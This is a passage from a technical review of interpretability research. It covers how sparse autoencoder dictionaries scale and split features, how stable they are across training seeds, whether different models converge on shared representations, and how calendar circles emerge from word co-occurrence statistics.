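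Gao and colleagues found a similar power law in compute but warned against comparing errors across dictionary sizes, because a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. An infinite dictionary could hold a latent for every possible representation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, without revealing any structure in the model.

### How common a concept has to be

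Templeton and colleagues also tested which concepts had their own latent, using 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). They counted how often each word appeared in a sample of text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was similar across the categories and slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

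Live latents are those that respond to some input. About 2 per cent of the latents in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, leaving roughly 1, 3 and 12 million live latents. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

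The rule explains why even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. The reconstruction may still represent the missing boroughs through combinations of broader latents, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The researchers also could not tell whether frequency in the autoencoder's training text or in Claude's is what matters, because the two texts were so similar.

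### Spending latents on curved surfaces

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* derives the scaling from how an autoencoder divides its latents among features. It adapts a model that Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, had developed for the capacity of neural networks. Suppose that the i-th most common feature has frequency p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)), and that an autoencoder spends n_i of its N latents on it. If each latent serves only one feature and the features lie in perpendicular subspaces, the total loss is

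p₁·L(n₁) + p₂·L(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = N,

where L(n) is the loss on a feature that has n latents. Perpendicular subspaces are a simplification, since features in superposition overlap.

In the simplest case, every feature is a single direction that is either on or off. One latent is enough to reconstruct such a feature completely, so the best dictionary of N latents has one for each of the N most common features. The loss from the remaining features falls as N^(−α), which follows from the same sum as in weak superposition.

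An autoencoder can use many more latents on a curved feature, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. Four latents are enough to reconstruct any point on a circle. With dozens, each can cover a short arc, an arrangement called tiling, so the autoencoder needs less total activation for each point and incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The theory assumes that tiling lowers the loss on every feature as L(n) = n^(−β), where n is the number of latents used on that feature.

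At the best allocation, one more latent must reduce the loss by the same amount wherever it goes. The reduction for feature i is β·p_i·n_i^(−β−1), and setting this equal for all features gives

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−g), where g = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

A feature cannot have less than one latent, so the allocation stops at the rank D where n_i falls to 1. D is then the number of features the autoencoder discovers, and n_i = (D/i)^g. Adding up the latents gives

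N = D^g·(1 + 2^(−g) + 3^(−g) + … + D^(−g)).

If α is below β, g is below 1 and the sum in brackets grows as D^(1−g)/(1−g). The powers of D combine to give N ≈ D/(1−g), so the number of discovered features grows in proportion to dictionary size. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the autoencoder finds about one feature for every four latents at any dictionary size.

If α exceeds β, then g is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. N is then proportional to D^g, and

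D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the number of features found, D, grows as N^0.75, where N is the number of latents, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents would find about 5.6 times as many features. A dictionary of 1 million latents would find about 12,400 features, and one of 10 million would find about 69,000. More than a quarter of the latents would tile the single most common feature.

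The error curve is not enough to determine which case applies. The loss falls as N^(−α) in the first and N^(−β) in the second, so a measured exponent gives only the smaller of α and β. The frequency threshold has the same ambiguity. The rarest discovered feature has a frequency proportional to D^(−(1+α)), or N^(−(1+α)) in the first case and N^(−(1+β)) in the second. The threshold for Claude 3 Sonnet fell roughly as 1/N, which suggests that either α or β is small but does not determine which one.

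### Whether real dictionaries tile

A single curved feature could be enough to cause harmful tiling. In a simulation where only the most common feature could be tiled, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured just 3 million features. To test whether such features are realistic, the researchers trained autoencoders on artificial surfaces. On the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling as latents were added, up to at least 10,000, and β was only about 0.05. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if the feature varied in strength, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The paper calls this probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling in practice.

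Estimates of α don't settle the matter either. The paper measured how steeply latent frequencies fall with rank in two dictionaries for Gemma 2, found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and took α to be between 0.5 and 0.7. But by its own definition the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative. The steeper slopes that Peter and Søgaard fitted for Gemma imply an α between 0 and 0.2. Tiling would also change the frequencies of latents, so latent frequencies don't reliably show how frequent features are.

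Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for tiling directly in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five kinds of autoencoder on one layer and examined curved features such as years, colours and temperatures. The autoencoders spread each feature over many more latents than the feature has dimensions, and the latents were partly redundant. For years, some latents responded to the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. The study shows that real dictionaries use extra latents on curved features, but it doesn't show that the number keeps rising as dictionaries grow, as the pessimistic case requires.

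### An exponent for every layer

Gao and colleagues fitted their joint formula at one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a version without the irreducible term at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 published autoencoders. The exponent for dictionary size varied with depth, so a single exponent does not describe even one model. It started high, fell to a low point in the middle layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through, where it came within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value of 0.18 at k = 50.

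Zaher and colleagues then tried to predict each layer's exponent from the shape of its representations. In the larger model, a measure of curvature alone accounted for 93 per cent of the variation between layers. Curvature changes with depth, so depth could have been the cause. To check, they left out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the rest. Curvature and intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions one can move along a surface) predicted the missing layers better than any curve based on depth.

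They also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature varied independently. Dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature how much error remained at the largest size. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. Curvature is therefore a plausible cause of the irreducible term, because a sum of a few directions is flat and can't exactly match a curved surface. In the Gemma models, the evidence for this is limited to six layers.

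The Gemma exponents are less reliable than one might expect from the number of autoencoders, because most layers have only two dictionary sizes and a power law fits any two points exactly. Zaher and colleagues also note that irreducible error, the part that a larger dictionary cannot remove, makes the fitted exponent too small. Curvature may therefore predict the exponents largely because it raises the irreducible error.

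### Feature splitting

A scaling law for features would also need latents to be a consistent unit, but they change as the dictionary grows. Templeton and colleagues saw feature splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet, where their smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) separates splitting from discovery by moving latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes. A latent from the larger dictionary carries new information if adding it to the smaller one lowers the error there. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice. New latents generally had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary. By that cutoff, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary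 were new compared with a dictionary half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

Some of the other latents combined several older ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with room for nine can instead have one latent for "blue square", one for "red circle" and so on, with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, even though they contain no new information. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the latent directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. Across all the directions, such parts accounted for 55 per cent of the variance, so the decomposition is only approximate.

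*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that only a third of the latents are new when a dictionary doubles in size. Repeating this measurement over many doublings could help decide between the two cases of the tiling theory. The share of new latents should stay constant if α is below β, but shrink by about 16 per cent with each doubling if, for example, α = 1 and β = 0.5. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained cover seven doublings, from 768 latents to 98,304. However, the test would need a better criterion for new latents than cosine similarity, because two latents that tile distant parts of one surface can point in very different directions.

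### Retraining from another seed

If a dictionary listed the model's own features, retraining it from different random starting values should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with the same model and the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximise overall similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its input weights and its output direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 30 per cent of latents were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. For dictionaries of 32,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 per cent were shared, and about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one of nine runs.

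The overlap fell as the dictionaries grew, whereas one would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries were closing in on a true list. It also fell as k increased, but rose with longer training. Older autoencoders, which penalise total activation instead of fixing k, had more latents in common. Gao and colleagues had found that the error also falls faster with dictionary size under TopK than under the older method, so both the exponent and the list of latents depend partly on the type of autoencoder.

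Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement under a looser criterion, which compared only output directions. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. The stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction, while the unstable ones were rarer and often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Training on up to 10 billion tokens still left about 8 per cent unstable.

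Together, the unstable latents covered nearly the same subspace in every run, so they were not random. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed but divided the plane differently each time. Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that a curved surface can be tiled in many equally good ways, so different seeds should give different latents.

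A low reconstruction error does not rule out such differences. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct data that vary along a single direction v. For example, one autoencoder can use two latents that each point 80 degrees away from v, on opposite sides. When both are equally active, their components perpendicular to v cancel and only v remains. A second autoencoder can do the same with two latents whose sideways components are perpendicular to those of the first pair. Both autoencoders have zero error, but no latent in one has a cosine similarity above about 0.03 with any active latent in the other.

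*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in practice. The paper compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2, reconstruction after 5 million tokens was close to that of the large run, but only 2 per cent of the latents closely matched those of the large run. At 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Reconstruction error can therefore stop improving long before the set of latents stabilises.

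The dictionary scaling laws are best understood as describing how well a particular kind of autoencoder can approximate a particular layer. They depend on the shape of the model's representations at that layer, how often concepts occur in the text, and the researcher's choice of k and sparsity rule. A law about the model alone would have to describe something that stays the same when the autoencoder's seed and dictionary size change. The subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found are better candidates than individual latents, but the group tested them across seeds at only one dictionary size.

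## Whether different models learn the same representations

Cross-model universality can mean several things, some stronger than others. Independently trained models might contain the same neurons. They might represent the same features, but along different directions in each model. Or they might have the same similarity structure, so that two inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. These claims differ in which changes of coordinates would leave them true. For example, stretching a representation along some directions changes the distances between inputs, but a linear probe can still read every feature. Two models can therefore share all their features and still differ in which inputs they represent as similar.

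### Neurons that recur

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. One of them, universality, is that analogous features, and analogous circuits of connected features, form across models and tasks. They had found curve-detecting neurons in four image models with different designs. The same models also had neurons that respond when there is fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which probably help to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features".

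Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that two neurons can be highly correlated without representing the same feature. For example, one might detect fur and the other dogs' bodies. A better test would establish what a neuron detects in each model and then show that similar weights connect it to similar neighbours.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training and found that their share rose from under 5 per cent after 100,000 steps to nearly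 6 per cent after 300,000. Switching them off changed the models' predictions, while switching off all the other neurons, about 94 per cent of the total, reportedly changed little. If this surprising result is right, the recurring neurons affect predictions far more than their number would suggest.

Many neurons may be correlated because they respond to the same common words or punctuation. This is a bigger problem than sampling noise, which would produce a correlation of only about 0.0001 between two unrelated neurons over 100 million tokens. A suitable null model (a comparison case in which the claimed effect is absent) would use random directions in the same layer, which also respond to the text but have no special status.

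### Features up to a change of coordinates

If two models represent the same features along different directions, a linear map should convert one model's representations into the other's. Model stitching tests this by running an input through the early layers of one model, applying a trained linear map and passing the result to the later layers of another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such experiments. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a model trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise scenes, and the hybrid still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2022, other researchers connected an image model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combination could caption pictures.

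A successful stitch shows that the second model can use the information the first provides, but not that both models divide this information into the same features. Identifiability theory predicts that the models' representations will agree up to a linear map, but only under idealised conditions.

Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct comparison. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained them on various models and compared the latent strengths instead of the raw activations. The latent strengths often agreed better between image and text models than the activations did. Agreement was also higher for common words. The results suggested that the noise in a word's representation shrinks as one over the square root of the word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the noise. One would expect this scaling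 if models estimate a word's meaning from a sample.

The comparison shows that the same inputs have similar codes across models, which is a weaker result than showing that individual latents match. Even dictionaries trained on the same layer with different seeds have limited overlap in their latents, so researchers testing for matching latents would have to compare the overlap between models with the overlap between seeds.

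### Two measures of similarity

To compare similarity structures, researchers give both models the same n inputs, or matching inputs such as images for one model and their captions for the other. For each model, they compute the inner product of every pair of representations, which gives an n × n table called a kernel. The kernels have the same size even if the models have different widths.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the average representation from each model's representations, computes the two kernels K and L, and takes the cosine between them:

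CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²).

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that the result lies between 0 and 1, and that rotating or uniformly scaling either representation doesn't change it. The mutual nearest-neighbour score finds the k inputs closest to each input in each model, then averages the share that the two lists have in common. It ignores the size of the inner products.

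Suppose three models represent a cat, a dog, a car and a bus in two dimensions. The first coordinate separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates small things from large ones.

| Model | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | Nearest to the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 1) | dog |
| B | (−5, −4) | (−5, 4) | (5, −4) | (5, 4) | dog |
| C | (−4, −5) | (−4, 5) | (4, −5) | (4, 5) | car |

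The cat's inner products with the four inputs are (41, 9, −9, −41) in model B and (41, −9, 9, −41) in model C. The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so the CKA of B and C is

(1,681 − 81 − 81 + 1,681) / (1,681 + 81 + 81 + 1,681) = 0.91.

But with k = 1, B and C have no nearest neighbours in common, so their neighbour score is 0. Models A and B have a CKA of 0.90, almost the same as B and C, but their neighbour score is 1. CKA depends mostly on the large contrasts in a representation, while the neighbour score depends only on which inputs are closest.

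### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and texts correspond to the shadows in this analogy.

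Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models and found that those that performed well on a wider range of tasks shared more nearest neighbours with one another. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to image models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models. The highest score was 0.16 with k = 10, meaning that about 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours matched on average. Random pairing would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The agreement is well above chance but far from complete, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

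The theoretical argument in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" assumes a world of discrete events, each corresponding to exactly one image and one text. A contrastive learner, which learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs, does best when the inner product of two representations equals their observations' pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Levy and Goldberg had found nearly the same result for word vectors. Because of the one-to-one correspondence, two images occur together exactly as often as the matching texts, so the image learner and the text learner end up with the same kernel.

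The argument implies that all distances will agree, a much stronger claim than that neighbours will. It also depends on the one-to-one correspondence, which real data lack. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and no picture fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". In line with this, more detailed captions increased the agreement between models. Colours are a more favourable case. Arranging them by how often they occur together in photographs gives roughly the same result as text-trained models do, and both arrangements resemble human perception.

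Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that even strong agreement between models would not show that they represent reality. A state that responds to dogs also responds to the light dogs reflect, and to a horse in poor light. A similarity score can't determine which of these the state represents, so they argue that researchers have to study how the rest of the model uses it. Their objection is to the conclusion about reality and doesn't dispute the measured agreement.

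### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on CKA without being more alike. Suppose we shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images. The average CKA is then

√(D_A·D_B) / (n − 1),

where D_A and D_B are the effective dimensions of the two representations, meaning roughly how many directions contain most of their variation. With an effective dimension of 100 each and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.10. Wider models tend to have higher effective dimensions, so their chance similarity is higher too. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance score is k/(n − 1) whatever the width.

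Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 such pairs, so the maximum will be high partly by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model many times. After each shuffle they recompute all the layer pairs and record the maximum. If τ is the value that only 5 per cent of these maxima exceed, the calibrated score is

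s_cal = max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models and calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after rotating one representation onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
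| mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA sensitive mainly to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those inputs are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern for video and text.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, pointed out that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. They added a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The overlap between trees still grew with capability after calibration. But every such tree contains the link from each input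 to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that these made up about 88 per cent of the links that two models shared, so the overlap between trees is mostly another measure of nearest neighbours.

### Calibrating the best layer

The same paper, a reply from October 2026, argues that calibration itself can make a global trend disappear. The threshold τ depends on the layers with the highest effective dimension, even if the best match occurs in other layers. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large one has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the small model ranks higher after calibration.

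Shi, Han and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and CKA. The correlation is 1 if CKA always rises with model size and −1 if it always falls.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When the layer was chosen in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. A version of CKA with a chance level of zero also kept its trend.

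Calibration is still a valid way to test whether two models have anything in common. The problem is treating the calibrated scores as amounts that can be compared between models. But the reply doesn't establish global convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to show a significant trend. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which the team had not expected.

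How the activations are prepared matters just as much. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before they scale each representation to length 1. When Shi, Han and colleagues left out the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at mid-depth changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbours. Even the better-supported neighbour trend therefore depends on a processing choice unrelated to what the models learned.

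Most of the disagreement between the models is real and doesn't come from their putting the same order of distances on different scales. When the team predicted one model's distances from the other's, allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the discrepancy.

### How fine the agreement is

The neighbour score also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) increased the number of image–caption pairs from 1,024 to a million. Agreement fell, and the trend toward higher agreement in more capable models weakened. In a small collection, a dog's ten nearest neighbours might be assorted animals, but in a very large one they might all be dogs of the same breed. With the number of neighbours k fixed, models must therefore agree on finer distinctions to score well on a larger collection.

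Shi, Han and colleagues measured the effect on collections of 256 to 16,384 images. As the collection grew, the median score for image–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The score expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so agreement rose from about 2 to about 14 times chance. When k grew in proportion to the collection, the score was nearly constant. For Pythia models that differed only in random seed, the score hardly changed even with k fixed. So models trained in the same way agree on fine distinctions, while image and language models agree mainly on coarse ones.

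*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that, among newer language models, the representations of more capable models are still more similar to those of image models if the captions are clean and informative. This similarity remains far below that between models of the same modality.

### Untrained models

Shuffling the inputs can show that two models have similar representations, but not that training caused the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with the trained parameters replaced by random ones.

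| | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |

They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer architecture and that training makes the models' representations less similar. The inputs probably contribute to the similarity too. A random network preserves some of the structure of its input, so two problems with similar wording can have similar representations in every untrained model. Training may replace this shared sensitivity to wording with a partly shared sensitivity to meaning. CKA would then fall even though the models had learned something in common.

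The result shows that a CKA of 0.6 between two language models is no evidence of learning, but it doesn't refute the claim that better models are more alike. The problem should be smaller for images and captions, which share no words or pixels, but only the same test with untrained models could confirm that.

Two other findings fit the Platonic hypothesis poorly. The trained models' representations were more similar on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. Similarity was also much lower after the layer where a probe could first detect whether the answer would be correct, falling from 0.875 before that point to 0.274 after it. If models share a representation of reality, they seem to share it mainly while processing the question.

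### The same features in different arrangements

Superposition can make two models look different even if they represent exactly the same features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, describe a representation as y = Az, where z lists the strengths of v features and the columns of A are their directions in m dimensions. The inner product of two inputs is then z_iᵀGz_j, where G = AᵀA is the table of overlaps between directions. For uncorrelated features of equal variance and a large number of inputs,

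CKA ≈ tr(G_A·G_B) / √(tr(G_A²)·tr(G_B²)).

Suppose two models each store four features in two dimensions as opposite pairs, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues often found in their toy networks. Model A pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while Model B pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Each G has four 1s on its diagonal and four −1s off it, but the −1s are in different places. The numerator is therefore 4 and the denominator 8, so the CKA is only 0.5, even though both models have the same features and can recover them equally well.

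If each model represents its features in its own random directions, CKA is about m/(m + v), where m is the number of dimensions and v is the number of features. With 50,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, two models with identical features would score only 0.08. At twice the width they would score 0.14, so wider models can look more alike just because they compress their features less. Shuffling the inputs can't correct for this, because the models do share features. In simulations, two models that shared only some features scored higher than two narrower models with identical features.

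The effect in real models is probably smaller, because some features are much more common than others and similar training may produce similar directions. Liu, Issa and colleagues found that sparse-autoencoder latents aligned better than raw activations in pretrained image and language models. Bangachev and colleagues found the same. Superposition predicts this result, but sparse codes could also align better because they leave out noise.

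Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why an input can have the same neighbours in different networks, but at different distances. In their model, every network assigns the same few attributes to an input, but the attributes' directions and strengths differ between networks. Inputs with many attributes in common stay close together in every network, as long as the noise and the overlap between directions are small. The exact distances vary from network to network because they depend on the strengths.

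Training doesn't always determine the distances, even without superposition. A linear autoencoder compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. Stretching the compressed representation doesn't change the output if the second matrix undoes the stretch. Shi, Han and colleagues trained pairs of these networks from different seeds, and none of the 48 pairs met their standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however large the training sample. With weight decay, which favours one arrangement, agreement became reliable from about 4,000 examples.

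### A null model for each claim

No single baseline can test every claim about convergence, because each one removes a different source of similarity.

| Claim | Null model or reference | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| the same neurons recur | random directions in the same layer | correlations that come from the text |
| dictionaries contain the same features | dictionaries of one model trained from different seeds | instability of the autoencoder |
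| two models have some similarity structure in common | shuffled inputs, with the choice of layer repeated after each shuffle | width, depth and selection |
| training creates the similarity | untrained models with the same architectures and inputs | architecture and surface similarity |
| larger models have more features in common | identical features stored along random directions at each width | reduced compression |

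The evidence best supports convergence on coarse neighbourhoods. Image and language models agree on which inputs are close together far more often than chance, and in most tests the agreement grows with capability. Whether models also converge on the distances between inputs is unresolved, and only a small minority of neurons recur across models. The neighbourhood result is still a trend, because no theory predicts how large the agreement should be. A law would require deriving the agreement score for a given pair of models, number of inputs and number of nearest neighbours compared (k), then showing that the result holds under different ways of preparing the activations.

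## Whether the regularities come from the data or from learning

Two models may represent the same inputs as similar because they learned from similar text, or because training pushes any network towards similar representations. The same two explanations are possible for most of the other candidate laws. Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system in terms of its dataset, architecture, task and learning rule. The dataset is one source of regularities, and the other three components together are the second.

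### Experiments that separate the two

| Experiment | If the regularity stays | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| change the corpus, keep the learner | it comes from learning, or from something the corpora share | the altered statistics are part of the cause |
| change the learner, keep the corpus | it comes from the data, or from something the learners share | the altered part of the learner is necessary |
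| leave the network untrained | the input and the architecture are enough | training is necessary |
| count the corpus, with no network | the data are enough | the data alone are not enough |

Word analogies pass the last test in the table, because factorizing a matrix of word counts solves them about as well as word2vec does. Researchers have run versions of the first test on the exponents in scaling laws for loss, but they still disagree.

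Every trained network depends on both its data and its learning process, so the answer "both" is informative only when someone measures how far a quantity moves when each one changes. If a new corpus moves an exponent from 0.2 to 0.4 and a new optimizer moves it from 0.20 to 0.21, the data matter far more over that range. The shares don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because a regularity that needs both ingredients disappears entirely when either one is removed.

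### Why the months form a circle

The strongest case that the regularities come from the data concerns the circles that Engels and colleagues found for days and months in language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives such circles from word counts. It starts from M*, a table of how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict. The main assumption is that the excess for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, so January and March should have the same value as June and August. This is a good approximation on Wikipedia, where the excess falls roughly exponentially with distance.

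The seasons make a smaller example. Suppose the excess is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

| M* | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Its eigenvectors are waves:

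| Eigenvector | winter | spring | summer | autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

The constant eigenvector has the same value for every season, so it doesn't separate them. The next two eigenvectors place winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. These two eigenvectors have equal eigenvalues, so the two axes have the same scale.

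The same argument works for twelve months. Let C(d) be the excess for months d apart, and multiply the table by the wave cos(2πj/12), where j is the number of the month. The result for month j is

Σ C(d)·cos(2π(j + d)/12).

The months d ahead and d behind have the same C(d), so their sine parts cancel. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

λ = Σ C(d)·cos(2πd/12).

The sine wave has the same eigenvalue λ, and faster waves, with two or more cycles a year, work the same way. Because C(d) falls smoothly with distance, the slowest pair of waves has the largest eigenvalue after the constant. This pair produces the circle, and the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. If the excess falls by a factor of about 2.7 over half a year, the formula for the exponential case makes the two-cycle wave about half as large as the one-cycle wave.

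Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, again made of waves. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow this curve, with kinks around the two world wars. The kinks appear because Wikipedia has an unusual number of articles about those years, which breaks the assumption that only the distance between years matters. Karkada and colleagues computed these vectors directly from M*, so the shapes do not depend on training a network.

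### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

To test whether the circle depends on how often months appear together, Karkada and colleagues set all the entries for pairs of months to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance. In 1,000-dimensional vectors built from a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still lay on a circle in the right order, and their inner products were close to the deleted values.

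As with word analogies, the rest of the vocabulary carries the same information, because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. In the team's model, the time of year t is a latent variable, one that affects the text without being recorded in it. Word i has a favourite time t_i, and its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)·[1 + g(t − t_i)],

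where g is a bump centred on zero. Averaging over the year makes the pointwise mutual information of any two seasonal words depend only on the gap between their favourite times, so the table for all N seasonal words is circulant. Its main eigenvalues grow in proportion to N. Deleting the months' co-occurrences changes only 144 entries, however large N is, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors hardly move.

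In a further test that supports this account, the team kept only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again without the month pairs, and recovered the circle. The circle did not appear when they replaced the seasonal words with the numbers "one" to "seventeen". The deletion experiment is therefore consistent with the data being the source of the circle, because removing the circle would require removing the seasons from the whole vocabulary.

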